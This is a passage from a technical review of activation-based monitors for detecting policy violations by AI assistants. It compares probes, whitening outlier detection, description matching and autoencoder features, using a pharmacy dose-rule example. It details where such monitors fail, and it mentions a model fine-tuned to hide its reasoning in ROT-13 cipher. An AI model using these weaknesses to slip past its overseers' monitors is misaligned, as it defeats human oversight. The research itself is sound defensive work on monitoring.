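They also had GPT-4o-mini write more spam, using the few real positives as examples. Doubling the positives with this generated spam raised AUROC by 0.026 and the true-positive rate by 10.4 points, about as much as doubling the number of real positives. At ten or twenty times the original number, performance fell, especially when there were very few real examples to start from. Probes on sparse-autoencoder features, however, kept improving. Some of the generated emails were very similar to one another, and the researchers suspect that the probes began to fit GPT-4o-mini's style.

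This seems to conflict with McKenzie and colleagues' success with entirely synthetic data. One likely explanation is that GPT-4o-mini wrote only spam, while all the legitimate emails were real, so the generator's style became evidence of spam. If one generator writes both classes, its style appears in both and is much less useful for predicting the label. So if the pharmacy adds many generated violations to its real logs, it should probably add generated near-misses too.

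Both tasks were easier than the pharmacy's. Spam is a simple concept for a modern language model, and Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only the emails the model could classify correctly when asked. The negatives were ordinary emails rather than near-misses. The results support collecting permitted conversations in bulk, but they don't show that five violations are enough for a fine-grained rule.

### Eighty examples or several hundred

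*Coverage, Not Difficulty, Sets How Much Synthetic Data an Activation Probe Needs* (Checkervarty, 2026) examines how much synthetic data a probe needs when it has no real examples. It compares three concepts: high-stakes situations, replies that could harm a person, and replies that follow the user's instruction. Four generators produced the data. The probes read activations from Gemma-3-27B-IT, an open model from Google, and were tested on fourteen datasets.

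Each generator worked from two prompts. The general prompt contained a definition of the concept and an example. The detailed prompt added a paragraph describing the kinds of conversation in the test data. These are the AUROCs, averaged over the four generators:

| Concept | General prompt, 590 examples | Detailed prompt, 80 examples | Detailed prompt, 590 examples | Largest loss for any generator from cutting 590 to 80 |
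|---|---|---|---|---|
| High-stakes situation | 0.88 | 0.92 | 0.93 | 0.024 |
| Harmful reply | 0.89 | 0.86 | 0.89 | 0.055 |
| Reply follows the instruction | 0.71 | 0.71 | 0.84 | 0.208 |

For the first two concepts, 80 examples do nearly as well as 590. With 80, the instruction probe loses between 0.08 and 0.21, depending on the generator. In the last row, 80 examples from the detailed prompt did as well as 590 from the general one, which shows how much it helps to know the traffic. Checkervarty wrote the detailed paragraph knowing how the test sets were built, so it drew on more than the concept's definition. For every probe, a few hundred or more labelled conversations from the same sources as the test data also determined when training stopped. A pharmacy working from its rule alone would have neither that knowledge of the traffic nor those labelled conversations.

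The instruction task is the closest of the three to checking an arbitrary policy. Its test conversations come in pairs that share the user's messages and differ only in the final reply, so a probe cannot infer the label from the topic. It usually cannot infer the label from the reply alone either, because a reply that obeys one instruction can violate another. The probe therefore has to detect whether one text meets a requirement set by another. Replies can also fail in unrelated ways. In Checkervarty's tests, they refuse harmless questions, contradict a source they were supposed to follow, or answer an earlier question again.

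This variety explains most of the extra data. Checkervarty fitted a curve to each probe's AUROC as the number of examples grew:

$$A(n) = L + \frac{U-L}{1+(n/m)^{-k}}$$

Here $L$ is the starting level, $U$ is the level the curve approaches and $k$ is its steepness. The half-gain size $m$ is the number of examples needed for half of the total improvement. Its median was 22 for the high-stakes and harmful concepts and 164 for instruction-following. But when the probe was trained only on the kind of conversation it would be tested on, $m$ was between 7 and 17 for all three concepts. Instruction-following had the higher median because its probes transferred less well between kinds of conversation. A probe trained on one kind had an AUROC of 0.59 on the others, not far above chance, compared with 0.87 for real high-stakes conversations.

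The pharmacy can estimate its own needs from this. Checkervarty proposes multiplying the number of examples needed for a single kind by

$$R = 1 + 2(K-1)(1-T)$$

where $K$ is the number of kinds and $T$ is the AUROC when a probe trains on one kind and is tested on the others. If one kind teaches all the others perfectly, $T$ is 1 and so is $R$. If it teaches them nothing, $T$ is 0.5 and $R$ equals $K$. Suppose the pharmacy lists five kinds of conversation and measures a $T$ of 0.7. Then $R$ is 3.4, and it needs between 24 and 58 examples for half of the improvement. If the curve has a steepness of 1, it needs nine times as many, or about 210 to 520, for 90% of it. These are rough figures, since the multiplier was within a factor of two of the measured value on twelve of the fourteen datasets with real examples and on eight of thirteen with generated ones.

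More synthetic data can't fully close the gap with real data. Probes trained on generated examples levelled off at an AUROC between 0.84 and 0.96, while probes trained on real examples of the same kind reached 0.99 to 1.00, so the activations did contain the information. Improving the prompts used to generate examples helped more than generating more examples. When a language model read a test set and wrote prompts to imitate it, the best of these prompts beat the worst by up to 0.23 AUROC. Dropping the examples that a word-counting classifier found easiest made no difference, at least in data from adversarial attacks on the probes.

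With normally distributed scores of equal width, as assumed earlier, an AUROC of 0.84 means catching about 18% of violations, or nine of the pharmacy's 50 a day, at a false-positive rate of 1%.

However, the pharmacy may not need a probe as general as the instruction probe. Its rule is fixed, so its probe only has to detect unauthorised dose recommendations, which may be more like detecting harmful replies. Three of the four harmful-reply datasets pair the same prompt with a harmful and a harmless reply, so a probe that had learned only the topic would score at chance on them. Probes trained on 80 synthetic examples from the detailed prompt averaged 0.86 to 0.95 on those three datasets. This is probably the best evidence here that the pharmacy could train a useful probe for one rule without any real violations. A probe that must check compliance with whatever policy is in the prompt has a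 harder task.

### New conversations about the same concept

In McKenzie and colleagues' study, probes trained on synthetic examples had an AUROC above 0.99 on held-out synthetic examples. Their average AUROC fell to about 0.91 on six datasets from other sources, including medical transcripts and tool-using agents. The training data included no conversations from those datasets, but it did include thousands of examples of the concept. The test also left out cases that GPT-4o rated as middling, so it contained few of the borderline conversations that the pharmacy's monitor would find difficult to classify.

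McKenzie and colleagues recovered much of the loss by adding a little real data. Adding 32 labelled examples from the target data raised the average AUROC to 0.94, and adding 256 raised it above 0.97. Even with 256 real examples, probes trained on both real and synthetic data did better than probes trained on the real examples alone. These gains were measured only on the four datasets that had examples to spare for training.

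Before this extra training, the probes performed about as well as language-model monitors with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The strongest monitor, a prompted Llama-3.3-70B, caught 55% of high-stakes cases at a false-positive rate of 1%, compared with 43% for the best probe. With 256 target examples, the probes achieved a higher AUROC than the Llama monitor. But the researchers did not give the fine-tuned language-model monitors the same examples, so the result doesn't show that probes learn more from them.

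These figures apply if the pharmacy already has a probe for the dose rule and wants to use it on a new group of customers. They don't measure how well the probe would work if the rule changed.

### A new rule

Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, tested whether a probe uses the rule at all. Each case combines a written rule with a scenario, and the cases cover twenty areas such as data protection and healthcare privacy. Their monitor, which they call training-free, is a difference of means computed from ten to two hundred labelled pairs per area. They used further labelled pairs to choose the layer and the threshold. The monitor's average AUROC was 0.952.

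They then deleted the rule from every case and rebuilt the monitor, which had an AUROC of 0.955. Replacing each rule with one from a different area also gave 0.955, and results were similar for four larger models. The answers could be predicted from the scenarios alone, and a classifier based on word frequencies reached 0.931 without the rules. A high score on such a benchmark is therefore little evidence that a monitor can apply a new rule.

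The monitor did not transfer well between different types of rule either. When it was built from safety data and tested on compliance data, or the reverse, it performed at about chance, with AUROCs of 0.55 and 0.48. The drop was much larger than McKenzie and colleagues saw when they changed the data but kept the same concept.

To force monitors to use the rule, Sadhu and colleagues built a benchmark in which neither the rule nor the scenario alone predicts the verdict. In a pharmacy version, one rule might forbid recommending more than 400 mg and another might forbid recommending less. A reply recommending 800 mg breaks only the first rule, and a reply recommending 200 mg breaks only the second. Each rule and each reply appears once in a violation and once in a permitted case, so a monitor has to combine them.

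Existing directions scored between 0.50 and 0.54 on this benchmark. The best probe trained on it reached only 0.670 and got all four combinations right in 11% of cases, compared with 6.25% by chance. The task is solvable, since a language model that reasoned step by step before answering got all four right in 74% of a sample of 40. Probes that read a single pass through the model may fail because the model hasn't yet computed the comparison. However, the benchmark relies on numerical limits, which may be harder for a probe than a rule about whether the assistant recommended a dose at all.

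A probe trained for one fixed rule doesn't need to read that rule, because its weights already reflect it, but this becomes a problem when the rule changes. Suppose the pharmacy decides that its assistant may now recommend doses of over-the-counter painkillers. The old probe would keep flagging ibuprofen doses, and Sadhu and colleagues' results suggest that adding the new rule to the text wouldn't stop it. The pharmacy would have to generate examples of permitted conversations about painkillers, keep the examples of violations involving other medicines, and retrain the probe. If the change adds only one kind of conversation, Checkervarty's figures suggest that a few dozen new examples might be enough, though none of these studies tested an amended rule.

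## Measuring distance from compliant behaviour

Concept directions and probes both need examples of violations, and the pharmacy has hardly any real ones. But it has thousands of permitted conversations a day, so it could learn what those look like and flag anything far from them. *Training-Free Policy Violation Detection via Activation-Space Whitening in LLMs* (Rachmil, Betser and colleagues, December 2025) proposes a method of this kind, which treats a violation as an outlier relative to the activations of compliant behaviour.

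### Whitening

Distance needs a scale, because compliant conversations vary a lot in some respects, such as topic, and very little in others. The method takes activations $x_1, \dots, x_N$ from compliant conversations and computes their mean and covariance at each layer:

$$\mu = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} x_i \qquad \Sigma = \frac{1}{N-1}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(x_i-\mu)(x_i-\mu)^\top$$

The covariance $\Sigma$ records how much the activations vary along each axis and how the axes vary together. A whitening matrix $W$, chosen so that $W^\top W = \Sigma^{-1}$, rescales the space so that compliant activations vary equally in every direction. The score of a new activation $x$ is its length after whitening:

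$$y = W(x-\mu) \qquad s = \lVert y \rVert$$

In the earlier example, axis 1 measures how much a text is about medicines and axis 2 measures how strongly it recommends an amount. Suppose the pharmacy's compliant conversations have mean zero and covariance diag(4, 0.25). Their standard deviations are 2 and 0.5, so $W$ halves the first coordinate and doubles the second.

| Conversation | Position | After whitening | Score |
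|---|---|---|---|
| More about medicines than usual | (2, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| Recommends an amount more strongly than usual | (0, 2) | (0, 4) | 4 |
| Avoids amounts more firmly than usual | (0, −2) | (0, −4) | 4 |

All three are equally far from the average in ordinary distance. Whitening picks out the second, as the pharmacy wants, but it also picks out the third, in which the assistant was only being careful. A distance has no sign, so the method can't distinguish movement towards the violation from movement away from it.

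Squaring the score shows that it is a familiar quantity:

$$s^2 = (x-\mu)^\top W^\top W (x-\mu) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1}(x-\mu)$$

This is the square of the Mahalanobis distance, a standard statistical measure of how unusual a point is. The two methods differ only because Rachmil and colleagues keep the leading principal components, the directions in which compliant activations vary most. If $v_k$ is the $k$-th such direction and $\lambda_k$ the variance along it, the score becomes

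$$s^2 = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{\big(v_k \cdot (x-\mu)\big)^2}{\lambda_k}$$

Without this cut, the calculation fails on real activations. Qwen2.5-7B's activations have 3,584 entries, but 100 examples can vary in at most 99 directions. The variances in the other 3,485 directions are zero, and the formula divides by them. With a few thousand more examples, the smallest variances are no longer zero but tend to be too small, so harmless noise in those directions can dominate the score.

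Dropping components also discards information. If the pharmacy in the example keeps only the leading component, the dose recommendation at (0, 2) scores 0, because it differs only along the dropped component, where compliant conversations hardly vary. So the method works only if violations also stand out along directions in which compliant behaviour varies a lot. They seem to in Rachmil and colleagues' tests, where varying the number of components kept from 10 to 50 changed the results by only about four points.

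Violations are also harder to detect when their direction is unknown. Suppose $K$ is 50, activations are normally distributed, and a violation shifts them by four standard deviations along one component. The squared score averages 50 for compliant cases, with a standard deviation of 10, and 66 for violations. This gives an AUROC of about 0.84, whereas scoring only the shifted component would give 0.998.

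### Results on DynaBench

The main test uses DynaBench, a set of 543 test dialogues from *DynaGuard*, whose policies have a median of ten rules each. The results are F1 scores, which combine missed violations and false alarms:

$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

Here $TP$ counts the violations flagged, $FP$ the permitted cases flagged and $FN$ the violations missed. About half of the dialogues contain a violation, so a detector that flagged every dialogue would get an F1 of about 66 out of 100.

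| Detector | Model | F1 |
|---|---|---|
| Whitening | Qwen2.5-7B | 86.0 |
| Whitening | Qwen3-8B | 78.4 |
| Whitening | Llama-3.1-8B | 75.6 |
| Whitening | Gemma-2-9B | 75.2 |
| Whitening | Mistral-7B | 66.8 |
| Guard model trained on DynaBench | DynaGuard-8B | 73.1 |
| Language model asked to judge | GPT-4o-mini | 70.1 |
| Language model asked to judge | Qwen3-8B | 60.7 |

Whitening beat DynaGuard-8B with four of the five models, but the two-point leads with Llama and Gemma could be chance on a test of this size. With Mistral, whitening did hardly better than flagging everything. The choice of model changes the score by 19 points, more than any lead over DynaGuard. The pharmacy may not be able to choose, because it has to monitor the assistant it already has.

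Rachmil and colleagues report two scores for their best model, Qwen2.5-7B. It scores 86.0 in this main comparison but 82.2 in a comparison with other ways of finding outliers, where Llama-3.1-8B also scores lower than in the table, at 74.3. The lower scores may come from an earlier configuration. One stated lead over DynaGuard, 9.1 points, matches the 82.2, while the table implies a lead of 12.9. The Wizwand leaderboard *Policy Violation Detection on DynaBench (test)* lists 86.0. It seems safest to say that the best model leads DynaGuard-8B by 9 to 13 points.

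The comparison with other outlier methods supports keeping only the leading components. The full Mahalanobis distance scored 67.2 on Qwen2.5-7B, 15 points below whitening. Distance to the nearest compliant examples scored 78.5 on the same model, but only 66.2 on Llama-3.1-8B.

A monitor with a high F1 on a balanced test can still raise too many false alarms for the pharmacy. If the F1 of 86.0 came from catching 86% of violations with 86% of alarms correct, the false-positive rate would be about 14%. Each day, the pharmacy would catch 43 of its 50 violations and get about 1,400 false alarms.

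The test also doesn't show that the detector compares a dialogue with its policy. Sadhu and colleagues trained a word-counting classifier on part of the DynaBench test set, without the policies, and it reached an F1 of 88 on the rest. When they trained it on DynaBench's separate training set, its F1 fell to between 51 and 61. Whitening did not learn from the test labels in this way, so that doesn't explain its score. But violating and compliant dialogues in the test evidently differ in wording, and a detector could pick up a difference like that without using any rule.

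### Activations against the same model's verdict

Rachmil and colleagues applied whitening to the activations of the DynaGuard models and compared the results with the verdicts that the same models write.

| Size of DynaGuard model | F1 of whitening its activations | F1 of its written verdict | Lead of whitening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7 billion parameters | 77.6 | 65.2 | 12.4 |
| 4 billion parameters | 78.5 | 72.0 | 6.5 |
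| 8 billion parameters | 80.6 | 73.1 | 7.5 |

They conclude that the activations contain information about compliance that the model loses when it turns them into an answer. They may be right, and that would be a strong argument for activation monitors. However, whitening also had a threshold tuned on labelled examples and the written verdicts did not, so a fair test would tune both. Tuning raised the F1 of the safety classifier Qwen3Guard from 15.8 to 76.6 when Sadhu and colleagues reset its threshold using ten labelled pairs per area from their rule benchmark. DynaGuard would probably gain much less, because it was not working far outside its training as Qwen3Guard was.

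A second benchmark, τ-bench, tests whether an AI agent for an airline makes the right tool calls, though an incorrect call does not always violate policy. On real agent records, whitening had an AUROC of 0.87. If the scores for violations and compliant behaviour are normally distributed with equal variance, whitening would catch about 23% of violations at a false-positive rate of 1%, or about 12 of the pharmacy's 50 violations.

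The method took 0.03 seconds per case to read activations that Qwen2.5-7B had already computed, compared with 1.47 for GPT-4o-mini and 2.71 for DynaGuard-8B. If the assistant's activations are unavailable, a second model can read the transcript instead, but this took 0.98 seconds with Llama-3.1-8B. DynaBench's dialogues are fixed transcripts that the tested models did not write, so the score of 86.0 measures how well Qwen2.5-7B's activations reveal violations in someone else's replies. The pharmacy would be using the assistant's activations to monitor the assistant's own replies.

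### The data behind "training-free"

Rachmil and colleagues used GPT-4.1 to write prompts for each rule in DynaBench, write a compliant and a violating reply to each prompt, and check the results. They computed the means and covariances from the compliant replies, then used a small set of both kinds of reply to choose which layer to read and where to put the threshold. They sorted the policies into categories and computed separate statistics for each, which worked better than using one set for all policies.

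The method needs no human labels, but it does need examples written from the policy, including violations. Those examples apparently covered the same rules it was tested on. DynaGuard's training and test policies share no rules, but it does read the policy when it gives a verdict.

Sadhu and colleagues found that the choice of layer can account for much of a monitor's performance. They took random directions, which contain no information about compliance, and used labelled examples to choose the best of 17 layers for each. On new cases, these directions had an average AUROC of 0.71, rather than the 0.5 expected by chance. The whitening method also searches over layers, and the best layer depends on the category. Leaks of information are easiest to detect in earlier layers, and forbidden transactions in middle to late ones. A new kind of rule may therefore need a new search, with new examples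 of violations.

The method needs only a modest amount of data. Its F1 was 75.6 with 100 samples per category and 79.1 with 750. Abdelfattah and colleagues' kNNGuard, also "training-free", stores 50 allowed and 50 rejected prompts for each task and compares new prompts with both. For either method, the pharmacy could have a language model write the examples in an afternoon, and updating a mean and a covariance is quicker than retraining a probe.

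The threshold is a bigger problem. Rachmil and colleagues set it by maximising the true-positive rate minus the false-positive rate, which weights the two rates equally. At the pharmacy, one percentage point is half a violation a day in the true-positive rate but about 100 false alarms a day in the false-positive rate. The pharmacy would do better to set the threshold using its own permitted conversations, but the F1 scores don't show how many violations would then get through.

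### A rule from a new category

For each conversation, the detector picks the category with the most similar activations and uses that category's statistics. If the dose rule belongs to none of the existing categories, the detector assigns the pharmacy's conversations to the nearest one. If that category's compliant examples come from banking, for instance, ordinary talk about metformin could look like an outlier.

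Even if a monitor still ranks responses well after such a move, its threshold may no longer give the intended false positive rate. Sadhu and colleagues tested this by moving their difference-of-means monitor from one regulatory area to another. The AUROC fell by only 0.009 on average, but a threshold set for 5% false positives in one area gave a median of 7% in the others, and 26% or more in the worst twentieth of cases. At 26%, the pharmacy would get about 2,600 false alarms a day.

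They also ran Rachmil and colleagues' detector, with its published categories and thresholds, on their benchmark, which was built to force monitors to use the rule. Its AUROC was 0.498, and it never got all four combinations right. This is the only independent test of whitening on rules the detector had no examples of, and it is a hard test that nearly every fast detector failed. The result shows that the detector did not apply unfamiliar rules from their text, but not how it would do on a new rule that is easier to recognise from the reply alone.

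The pharmacy could instead fit a new category for its rule. Some of the compliant conversations would then contain doses, because the rule makes an exception for clinicians. Suppose one axis is 1 if the text identifies the user as a verified clinician, and another is 1 if the assistant recommends a dose. Suppose 80% of compliant conversations have neither, 10% have a clinician but no dose, and 10% have both.

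| Conversation | Score with both components | Score with the leading component only |
|---|---|---|
| No clinician, no dose | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Clinician, no dose | 3.0 | 1.3 |
| Clinician, dose | 3.0 | 2.5 |
| No clinician, dose (violation) | 4.5 | 0.7 |

With both components, the violation scores highest. Doses and clinicians appear together in the compliant data, the covariance reflects this, and a dose without a clinician breaks the pattern. Whitening can therefore represent an exception without any examples of violations. With only the leading component, the order reverses, and the permitted dose scores far above the forbidden one. A real detector keeps 10 to 50 components out of thousands, so it can apply the exception only if the relevant combination is among them. This remains a guess because Rachmil and colleagues' published scores don't isolate rules with exceptions.

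Some rules may not suit any version of the method. In the abstract of a talk for a conference run by OWASP (2026), a software-security foundation, Rachmil says that error analysis showed that the line between policies and instructions is unclear, and that treating instructions as policies leads to brittle failures. For example, a four-sentence reply breaks the instruction "Use no more than three sentences", but there is little reason to expect its activations to be far from those of a three-sentence reply.

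### Permitted but unusual conversations

An outlier detector flags rare conversations, many of which are permitted. A customer might write in Welsh, paste in a ten-page medical history, or ask about a veterinary medicine. If the compliant examples contain nothing similar, these conversations may score as high as a violation.

Prompt length alone can make a monitor less accurate. *Auditing and Adapting kNNGuard for Long-Context Prompts* (2026) tests kNNGuard with stored examples of at most 256 tokens and new prompts of more than 1,000. The long prompts occupy a different region of activation space, and the AUROC of the part that reads activations drops to between 0.513 and 0.598. Since kNNGuard compares each prompt with both allowed and rejected examples, the shift can bias it towards either verdict. Whitening measures distance from compliant examples only, so the same shift would probably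 cause mostly false alarms.

The obvious remedy is to take the compliant examples from the pharmacy's own logs, which contain the long and odd conversations in their natural proportions. The logs also contain violations, but a few of these have little effect on the mean and covariance. In the first example, if 0.5% of the reference conversations are unlabelled dose recommendations at (0, 2), as at the pharmacy, the score of such a violation falls only from 4 to 3.8. At 5%, it falls to 2.9. Violations affect the threshold more, as Shire and Kim's planted prompts showed, so staff should focus their checking on the conversations used to set it, starting with the highest-scoring ones.

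## Matching activations to a description of the rule

The methods described so far all need example conversations, even if a language model writes them. But a rule already describes what it forbids, and the monitored model can read that description. If the model's activations while reading "recommends a dose of a medicine" resemble its activations while recommending one, the pharmacy could turn the description directly into a detector and update the detector by editing the description.

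### Comparing live activations with a name

The simplest version runs a description through the model, stores the activation at its last token, and measures how closely live activations point in the same direction. The usual measure is cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors that point the same way, 0 for perpendicular vectors and −1 for opposite ones:

$$s = \frac{h \cdot r}{\lVert h\rVert\,\lVert r\rVert} \qquad r = a(\text{description}) - \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} a(\text{baseline}_i)$$

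Here $h$ is the live activation, $a(\cdot)$ is the activation for a text, and the baselines are unrelated words. *Representations of Text and Images Align From Layer One* (2026) uses 100 baseline words and averages activations over all of a text's tokens instead of using only the last token's activation.

The subtraction matters because activations share a large common offset, which makes any two of them look similar (Rumbelow, 2026, *Exemplar Partitioning for Mechanistic Interpretability*). For example, if the description is at (10, 1) and an unrelated conversation is at (10, −1), their cosine similarity is 0.98. Subtracting the shared offset, (10, 0), from the description lowers that similarity to −0.10, while a conversation at (10, 1) scores +0.10.

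Fang and Marks (2025), in *Unsupervised decoding of encoded reasoning using language model interpretability*, tested this kind of matching on a 70-billion-parameter model they had fine-tuned to reason in ROT-13, a cipher that moves each letter 13 places along the alphabet. They asked it 50 questions, such as which city is the capital of the state where the first American woman in space was born. To detect "Sally Ride", they took the activation at the last token of her name and subtracted the activations for random words. The similarity between the resulting vector and the model's activations peaked where the encoded reasoning mentioned her, well above a random control, although a text search for her name would have found nothing.

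This is zero-shot detection in the strict sense, except that finding the best layer (around layer 20) required knowing where the mentions were. But the concepts were only names of people and US states, and Fang and Marks measured average similarity rather than true-positive and false-positive rates. Researchers who study more complicated concepts tend to use examples. For instance, *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source* (2025) builds vectors for simple nouns from the noun alone, but uses 20 positive and 20 negative examples for complex concepts, which surely include an unauthorised dose recommendation.

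### Why a description need not resemble the act

The assistant's activations reflect instruction text when it reads the pharmacy's rule, but they reflect the tablets, the numbers and the customer's question when it writes "start with 500 mg twice a day". The two sets of activations share a topic but perhaps little else. The refusal "I can't recommend a dose of metformin" shares more words with the rule than the violation does, so a monitor that matches the rule's wording could flag the refusal and miss the violation. *Latent Safety Probes* (2026) similarly distinguishes recognising a harmful request from predicting an unsafe response, since a model can recognise the request and refuse it.

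Some indirect evidence suggests that models process descriptions and instances differently. In *Do different prompting methods yield a common task representation in language models?*, Davidson, Gureckis and colleagues (2025) gave models the same tasks either as an instruction, such as "Map a country to its capital city", or as a list of examples, such as Japan and Tokyo. For each form, they found the 20 attention heads (the separate units that make up an attention step) that contributed most to doing the tasks. The two sets shared only seven heads in Llama-3.2-3B and four in Llama-3.1-8B. They conclude that it will be difficult to monitor which task a model has inferred when tasks are presented in different forms. They compared two ways of setting a task, not a rule and a violation, but there is no obvious reason to expect models to process a rule and its violation more similarly.

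Negation causes another problem, because "do not recommend a dose" means the opposite of "recommend a dose" but differs from it by only two words. Most of the research on this concerns text-embedding models, which turn a whole text into one vector. *Learning Robust Negation Text Representations* (2025) reports that these models give a sentence and its negation high cosine similarity, because learning what words mean from the words around them makes the models insensitive to negation. *Semantic Adapter for Universal Text Embeddings* (2025) compares a headline about a polar bear study with a paraphrase and with a negated copy. The paraphrase should be much more similar to the headline than the negated copy is, but for most of the embedding models it isn't.

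The negation is still in the vector, however. *Similarity Is Not Logic* (2026) studies models that embed images and text together, and finds that adding "not" moves a text's embedding by 31% of its length, in a fairly consistent direction. If the two embeddings are equally long, their cosine similarity is

$$1 - \frac{0.31^2}{2} \approx 0.95$$

A trained probe could pick out the direction that represents "not", but cosine similarity compares the whole vectors, so everything else the two texts share can outweigh that difference. A chat model that follows instructions must represent the two sentences differently somewhere in its activations, so the pharmacy's assistant may do better than these embedding models. But a single similarity score over the whole activation would probably have the same weakness.

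The pharmacy could avoid the negation by describing only the forbidden act. It could also describe the permitted act and subtract that description's activation from the first. In the earlier two-axis example, violations average (3, 2) and explanations of medicines average (3, 0). If the activation for "recommends a dose of a medicine" is also (3, 2), an average explanation has a similarity of 0.83 to it, uncomfortably close to the average violation's similarity of 1. If the activation for "explains what a medicine does" is (3, 0), the difference between the two descriptions is (0, 2). The average explanation then has a similarity of 0 to that difference, and the average violation 0.55.

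The result is a difference-of-means direction built from one contrastive pair, which consists of two descriptions instead of two examples. It works only if the activations for a description are close to those for the acts it describes, which is uncertain. The exception for clinicians is even harder to capture, because "unless the user is a verified clinician" reverses the verdict while adding words about doses and medicine that could make the two descriptions more alike.

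### Choosing features by their labels

Instead of comparing whole activations, the pharmacy could look for the part of the activation that represents dose recommendations. The sparse autoencoders mentioned earlier make this possible by rewriting each activation as a sum of a few features from a large fixed set. Mallagundla and Patel (2026), in *Train on prefill, monitor at decode*, write the two steps as

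$$f = \sigma(W_{\text{enc}}h + b_{\text{enc}}) \qquad \hat{h} = W_{\text{dec}}f + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step computes how strongly each feature is active, and $\sigma$ sets weak values to zero. The second reconstructs the activation by adding up the active features' directions, which are the columns of $W_{\text{dec}}$. Training penalises reconstruction errors and the number of active features. Of the 16,384 features at a layer, only a small fraction are active on any token, and many respond to one recognisable concept.

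This training needs no labeled data. A language model then reads the texts that activate each feature and writes a short label for it. The pharmacy could search the labels for something like "dosage instructions" and use the matching feature's activity as its score, without providing any examples.

The main test of label-based selection is AxBench (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025), the benchmark from which Balasubramanian and Feizi took their ten concepts. It used 500 feature labels as concepts for each of four layers, two in Gemma-2-2B and two in Gemma-2-9B. One such label was "references to debugging processes and tools". GPT-4o-mini wrote texts that showed each concept, and the detectors had to distinguish them from texts that did not.

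| Detector | What it used for each concept | Mean AUROC |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 144 labelled examples | 0.942 |
| Linear probe | 144 labelled examples | 0.940 |
| Language model asked to judge | Description | 0.929 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by examples | 144 labelled examples | 0.917 |
| Word-counting classifier | 144 labelled examples | 0.914 |
| Autoencoder feature chosen by label | Description | 0.695 |

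The feature chosen by its label does far worse than the other detectors, even though the test favors it. Rumbelow points out that the benchmark involves no search. Each concept is the label of a known feature, so the label matches the concept exactly. The pharmacy would have to use the feature whose label came closest to its rule.

The feature labels seem to be a bigger problem than the features. When Wu and colleagues used the labelled examples only to choose a feature, the mean AUROC rose from 0.695 to 0.917. So the autoencoder usually has a feature that detects the concept, but often under another label. Wu and colleagues partly blame the automatic labelling, which tends to describe individual tokens and miss more abstract ideas. The descriptions were adequate for a language model that read the text, which reached an AUROC of 0.929.

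The true gap is probably smaller than the gap in these scores. GPT-4o-mini wrote the positive examples, while the monitored model wrote the ordinary negatives. The positives also came only from the concept's genre (text, code or mathematics), while the negatives came from all three. Detectors with access to examples could use these differences, as the word-counting classifier's score of 0.914 suggests, but a feature chosen by its label could not. However, label-selected features also trailed on Balasubramanian and Feizi's hard negatives, where genre helped less.

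A sparse feature with an AUROC of 0.695 can still be useful as an alarm. Suppose it is active on 39% of violations and never on permitted cases. The other 61% of violations tie with every permitted case, and each tie counts half, so the AUROC is 0.39 + 0.61/2 = 0.695. The pharmacy would catch 39% of its violations with no false alarms. But real features seem to fall well short of this. When Wu and colleagues added 3,600 negatives per concept, so that positives made up about 1% of the texts, the label-selected features still performed poorly.

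Better results with autoencoders generally come from choosing features by example. Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *NExT-Guard*, read the activations of a safety classifier, Qwen3Guard, and score each feature by

$$s_j = \frac{\mu_j^{\text{unsafe}} - \mu_j^{\text{safe}}}{\sigma_j^{\text{unsafe}} + \sigma_j^{\text{safe}}}$$

where $\mu$ and $\sigma$ are the mean and standard deviation of the feature's activity on unsafe and safe samples. They typically keep the top 32 features and weight each by its score. On three benchmarks of harmful prompts, this raised the average F1 to 90.8, compared with 84.4 for Qwen3Guard's own verdicts. Fang and colleagues call the method training-free, but choosing the features takes labelled samples. Using several features does make sense, because, as *MAxBench* (2026) notes, a single one may not correspond cleanly to a concept.

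If the pharmacy has examples anyway, it may not need an autoencoder. Mallagundla and Patel review conflicting results on whether autoencoder features work better than raw activations as classifier inputs. They cite practical guidance against using an autoencoder when the target concept is already known. In their tests on seven business topics, detectors using raw activations did as well as those using features only when they were several times larger. *Position* (2025) argues for using autoencoders to discover unknown concepts, but the pharmacy already knows what it wants to detect.

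### Learning a map from text to activations

If neither raw similarity nor labels reliably link descriptions to activations, a network could learn the link from many described concepts and apply it to a new one. The best-developed systems of this kind are designed for steering, which means changing a model's activations as it runs to change what it writes.

Sun, Baskaran and colleagues (2025), in *HYPERSTEER*, trained a network that takes an instruction such as "Output using C/C++ programming syntax" and produces a vector to add to the model's activations. They trained it on about 16,000 instructions derived from autoencoder labels, adjusting it so that the steered model would write the desired text. They tested it on 500 instructions held out of training. A judge model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for how well it followed the user's request, how well it followed the steering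 instruction, and how fluent it was. The final score combined the three.

| Method | Gemma-2-2B | Gemma-2-9B |
|---|---|---|
| Putting the instruction in the prompt | 0.762 | 1.091 |
| HyperSteer, given the instruction and the model's activations on the user's prompt | 0.608 | 0.934 |
| HyperSteer, given only the instruction | 0.373 | 0.633 |

These are good results for unseen instructions. On the smaller model, ReFT-r1, an AxBench method that fits a separate vector to each concept, scored 0.509. Scores also kept rising as Sun and colleagues added training instructions. The last row matters most for a monitor, because the pharmacy needs a fixed direction from the rule's text alone. A vector that depends on each conversation would be harder to use for comparing conversations.

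A direction can be good for steering but poor for detection, or the reverse, because a steering vector has to change what later layers do, while a detector needs a direction along which violations already differ from permitted cases. In Wu and colleagues' tests, linear probes had a detection AUROC of 0.940 but a steering score of only 0.098. Label-selected autoencoder features were much worse at detection, at 0.695, but better at steering, at 0.165. HyperSteer's steering scores are therefore weak evidence of how many dose recommendations its vectors would catch.

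In a side experiment, Sun and colleagues trained the text-only version to reproduce ReFT-r1's vectors, and it steered about as well as when they trained it on the steered model's output. This gives some reason to hope that the network could also detect concepts, because ReFT-r1 fits each vector to detect its concept as well as to steer, and had an average detection AUROC of 0.938 on AxBench. A network that reproduced such vectors accurately for new descriptions would be a zero-shot detector, but Sun and colleagues measured only the steering.

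*CE-FAM* (2025) maps in the other direction, from an image classifier's activations to text. A small network translates the activations into the space of CLIP, a model that embeds images and captions together, and the method scores a concept by how similar the translated activations are to the concept's name. The translator can be trained without any concept names, so adding a new concept requires only its name. A similar translator for language models would suit the pharmacy, but *Similarity Is Not Logic* found that similarity in a space like CLIP's fails to capture negation.

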